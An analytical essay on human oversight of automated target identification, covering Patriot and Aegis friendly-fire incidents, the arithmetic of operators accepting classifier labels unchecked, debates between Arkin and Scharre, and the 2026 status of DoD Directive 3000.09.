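Suppose a classifier marks one friendly vehicle in ten as hostile, and a soldier judging the same vehicles by eye makes the same mistake with one in ten. The army fires only if both identify a vehicle as hostile. If their mistakes are independent, both misidentify one friendly vehicle in 100 (0.1 × 0.1). If the soldier reads only the classifier's label, he approves all its mistakes, and the army still fires on one friendly vehicle in ten.

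Most people fall somewhere between the two. If the soldier accepts the label without looking in a share *c* of cases, and looks for himself in the rest, then

friends wrongly marked by both = 0.1 × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.1)

| Labels the soldier accepts without looking | Friends wrongly marked by both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 50% | 55 |
| 90% | 91 |
| All | 100 |

If a soldier accepts one label in ten without looking, the number of mistakes nearly doubles. A soldier who always looks can still share the machine's errors if the same conditions mislead both. Suppose dust hides one vehicle in five, and the soldier and the classifier each misjudge 30 percent of friends in dust and 5 percent of the others. Each is still wrong about one friend in ten overall, but both are wrong about 20 friends per 1,000, twice as many as if their checks were fully independent.

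An independent check by a soldier also lets some enemies go. If the soldier and the classifier each recognise 90 percent of enemies, and their misses are independent, requiring both to agree reduces the share engaged from 90 to 81 percent. A soldier who accepts every label keeps the share at 90 percent and works faster, but adds no protection against the classifier's mistakes. An army that judges its crews by speed and hits will therefore tend to prefer soldiers who accept every label.

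Besides information of their own, people need time to use it and the authority to stop the attack.

| Case | Information beyond the label | Time and authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American tanks, 1991 | A gunner saw hot wheels, typical of American vehicles, in his own sight | He could call out at once, and the others listened | They held fire |
| Battery south of Karbala, 2003 | The flight data behind the missile symbol | The crew were farther from the front and had longer | They held fire, according to unnamed soldiers |
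| Battery that hit the Tornado, 2003 | Almost none, because the label already reflected the missing IFF reply | About a minute, with authority to fire | They fired |
| USS *Sides*, 1988 | The captain had watched the airliner's behaviour on his own radar | He had no authority over the *Vincennes* and did not radio his doubts | The *Vincennes* fired |
| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 | A lawyer on the admiral's staff saw friendly tracks on the supposed missile | The officer who could have stopped the firing gave no order for almost five minutes | The ship fired a second missile |

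The cases are too few to prove a rule, and the Karbala account is anonymous, but both crews that held fire had information besides the label and enough time to act on it.

Montgomery objects that rules requiring human judgement rest on outdated assumptions about how much time people have, and assume that people judge better than machines. She is right about the fastest attacks, because nobody can usefully check a missile that will arrive in five seconds. But people can still decide earlier, and with more thought, where and for how long a system may fire by itself.

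Having time doesn't guarantee that people will use it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an article from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre, points out that AI tools that lighten mental work also encourage people to hand over their judgement. The officer who described accepting Maven's suggestions in quick succession may have been relying on careful checks by others, but the description does not suggest that the officer took a fresh look at each target.

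Bode and Watts name three conditions for meaningful human control. Operators must understand how the system works and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choices instead of over-trusting it. They must also be able to abort. Operators also need a separate source of information, which these conditions leave out. An operator who knows that Patriot sometimes mislabels aircraft has reason to doubt its symbols, but he cannot tell which ones are wrong if they are all he sees.

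This lesson carries over well, except that most planned strikes allow time for an independent check, which air defence often does not. A second analyst could look at different evidence, such as recent photographs or records of who uses the building, before seeing the machine's answer.

### Telling operators that a source has failed

In several of the earlier cases, the display gave no sign that a source had failed or was reporting on the wrong thing. Examples are the faulty IFF on the *Gettysburg*, the IFF console on the *Vincennes*, the receiver near Kandahar and the misaligned Iranian radar.

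Too many warnings can overwhelm a crew. Kahn and colleagues describe the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, when ice on parts of the aircraft caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the crew's responses stalled the aircraft. The flight system gave so many alerts at once that the crew had great difficulty recognising what was happening. General warnings can also fail. The Navy's 1991 manual had already told crews that IFF might be faulty, and volunteers in Bryant and Smith's experiment did no better when they knew their map was ten seconds late. Warnings also cannot cover faults that nobody has found.

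A measured failure rate is more useful than a general caution. A ship can regularly challenge aircraft it already knows are friendly, such as its own helicopter or jets in contact by voice, and count the replies. If 98 percent of friends normally answer, four or more missing replies out of 20 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand such checks. A crew that saw this many would have good reason to stop treating a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, even before engineers had found the cause. Counting replies would not catch every fault on the *Gettysburg*'s list, which also included out-of-date replies.

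The lesson applies to classifiers, but it is harder to follow because a classifier can fail on an unfamiliar scene without any broken part, unlike a transponder that has lost power, and may still give a high confidence score. Something outside the classifier has to detect the problem. Engineers can measure how far new images differ from the training images, or place known vehicles in the area and count how many the classifier labels correctly. A sudden change in the mix of labels may also indicate a problem, although it may only mean that the enemy has moved.

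### Training, organisation and the comparison of Patriot with Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare two military services that use similar technology in different ways. Both Patriot and Aegis can run with operators identifying targets, with the computer recommending targets, or with the computer firing unless someone stops it.

| | Patriot, US Army | Aegis, US Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | A single mode that labels tracks | Separate rules for IFF checks, for labelling and for removing false tracks, which crews can switch on individually |
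| Firing without an operator's order | Automatic engagement mode | A rule called "Auto-Special" |
| Usual practice | Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several sailors help to identify a track, even when the computer can do it |
| Notable errors | Tornado and F/A-18, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988, and a Super Hornet, 2024 |

A November 2024 study concludes that the Army developed a bias towards the system and the Navy a bias towards the human, and that neither bias removes the risk. The *Gettysburg* shot down the Super Hornet a month later, which fits the conclusion that relying on people is not enough.

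The *Gettysburg* case fits the study's labels less well. People aboard made the decisions, as Navy practice intends, but they also believed that IFF and Link 16 were showing them all the friendly aircraft. So a service that prefers human judgement can still trust its instruments too much. The study is also wrong that Aegis correctly identified the airliner in 1988.

The comparison also cannot separate the effects of organisation from those of design. Aegis crews can automate one step at a time and limit the automatic IFF check to a certain area, whereas Hawley complained that Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing. The Navy may have kept people involved partly because its equipment made that easier. Four errors over 36 years, in different wars, are not enough to show which service's approach is safer.

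*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to an enemy's tricks are design faults, and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It therefore calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Patriot's test reports support some of this. For years they called operator training inadequate for complex engagements, and training is a weak safeguard if an army repeatedly fails to do it adequately. The Weapon Safe function, a change to the equipment, dealt with accidental launches more directly than any training could.

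Other failures in 2003, such as the lack of a data link and Mode 1 codes at the battery that hit the Tornado, had little to do with design. Hawley adds that after the 1991 war the Army put less experienced soldiers in the crews and cut their training, while relying more on automation. A better interface would not have corrected those decisions.

Training and system design depend on each other, and this lesson carries over to AI target identification, although no evidence can establish that training matters as much as automation. Training helps only if the system gives operators something to use, and good design helps only if the unit has working links, current data and people who know the system's weak points. With a classifier, developers have to measure those weak points first, because an instructor cannot teach soldiers when to doubt it in snow, for example, if nobody has tested it in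 snow.

### Whether better machines would solve the problem

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. It feels no fear or anger, and it need not distort new evidence to fit an earlier assumption, an error Arkin counted among the causes of the *Vincennes* shootdown. Montgomery similarly thinks that AI used in self-defence could improve both a ship's survival and its compliance with the law when time is short, provided that people can predict, understand and trace what the AI does.

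Arkin's point about self-protection is the strongest, and signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of its effect. The unaided shooter in the earlier example, who thought shooting a friend four times as bad as sparing an enemy, fired on 62 percent of enemies and 4.5 percent of friends. If losing a robot matters only a tenth as much as losing the soldier, shooting a friend becomes 40 times as bad as sparing an enemy. A robot that is no better than the soldier at telling friend from enemy should then fire on 20 percent of enemies and 0.2 percent of friends. It shoots fewer friends only because it is more cautious, so an army would have to accept that it spares most enemies at first sight, although it could move closer for a better look. The argument does not help a Patriot battery, because holding fire endangers the people it defends.

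Machines' lack of emotion is a weaker argument. Patriot's software had no expectations, but it could only sort what it detected into the categories its programmers had supplied, and it put an aircraft into the wrong one. Trained classifiers also do poorly on Montgomery's conditions because people find them hard to predict and trace.

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first American policy on autonomous weapons, worries about how errors spread. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he argued that a faulty autonomous weapon may keep attacking the wrong targets until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition. Every copy may have the same fault, so many could attack friendly forces at once. Having a person approve each attack limits how far such errors spread.

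An invented example shows how the two sides differ. A force makes 100 attacks a day. People choose the wrong target 2 percent of the time and the machine 1 percent, so over a year people make 730 errors and the machine 365. Then the season changes, and the machine's error rate jumps to 20 percent until somebody notices. Each day at that rate adds 19 errors to the machine's usual one. Over the year, the machine still makes fewer errors than people only if someone notices within 19 days. The example leaves out Scharre's concern about many losses at once, which could decide a battle.

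How quickly people notice a targeting error depends on whom the machine hits. When the *Gettysburg* fired on its own side, someone reported it over the radio within moments. Civilians usually have no way to tell their attackers about a mistake, and investigators may take weeks to reach the site, if they get there at all. A machine could therefore keep hitting civilians by mistake for much longer than it could keep hitting friendly forces. A pilot can also repeat a mistake, as one reportedly did when he hit three F-15Es over Kuwait, but other pilots do not automatically copy it.

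Bode and Watts catalogued automated features in 28 air defence systems, a kind of weapon that at least 89 militaries use. They argue that decades of operating such systems have gradually made it seem normal for a person to watch a machine choose targets, and that this unspoken standard undercuts the United Nations talks on requiring meaningful human control. The evidence is mixed. After 2003 the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, and the Army made it easier to prevent automatic launches, so practice partly moved back toward human control. It is also hard to test whether air defence has changed what people accept in other weapons. But the reduced human role in air defence is justified by attacks that arrive in seconds, which is not the situation in most strikes on the ground. A government that cited air defence as a precedent for those strikes would be leaving out that justification.

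### Directive 3000.09 and its status in 2026

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American policy on the subject. It aims to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target. It lists causes of failure including human error, poor interaction between people and machines, lost communications, software errors, jamming and decoys. It calls for an acceptable level of risk but gives no figure, and explains that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing.

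| Lesson | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" does not mean hostile | A system must keep to the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator | How to treat unidentified objects, which is a matter for the rules of engagement |
| New threats and places | New senior review if a previously approved system's algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially | Some defensive systems need no senior review |
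| A useful human check | Designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | How much time or separate information a person needs |
| Failed sources | Clear feedback on the system's status, and monitoring for changes that call for new tests | Faults that nobody has discovered |
| Training | The services certify operators' training and review it periodically | How much training is enough |

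The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive this in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, do not need this approval. An operator can select a particular formation of tanks but not a type of tank, so a drone that looks for any T-72 is not semi-autonomous.

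Another exemption covers operator-supervised defences of bases and of crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or mass attacks. It seems to include Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes. The exemption makes sense for missiles that arrive in seconds, but it removes senior review for the kind of weapon involved in the 2003 shootdowns. The rules on testing, interfaces and training still apply. Bode and Watts wrote before this version appeared, but they would see the exemption as an example of the reduced human role becoming official policy.

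The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it appears not to cover software that recommends targets without being part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington research centre CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. Just Security argues for tighter definitions without a complete overhaul. Human Rights Watch (2023) went further and called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

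On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later Senator Gallego of Arizona (2026) wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth that the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" raised the risk of friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons and by AI that only recommends targets. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into hitting an ally to make the ally close its bases to American forces.

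According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in June the Senate Armed Services Committee put the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the annual defence bill. If Congress passes it, the Pentagon could no longer drop the phrase by rewriting its own policy. As of early December 2026, the 2023 text of the directive was still the latest public version.
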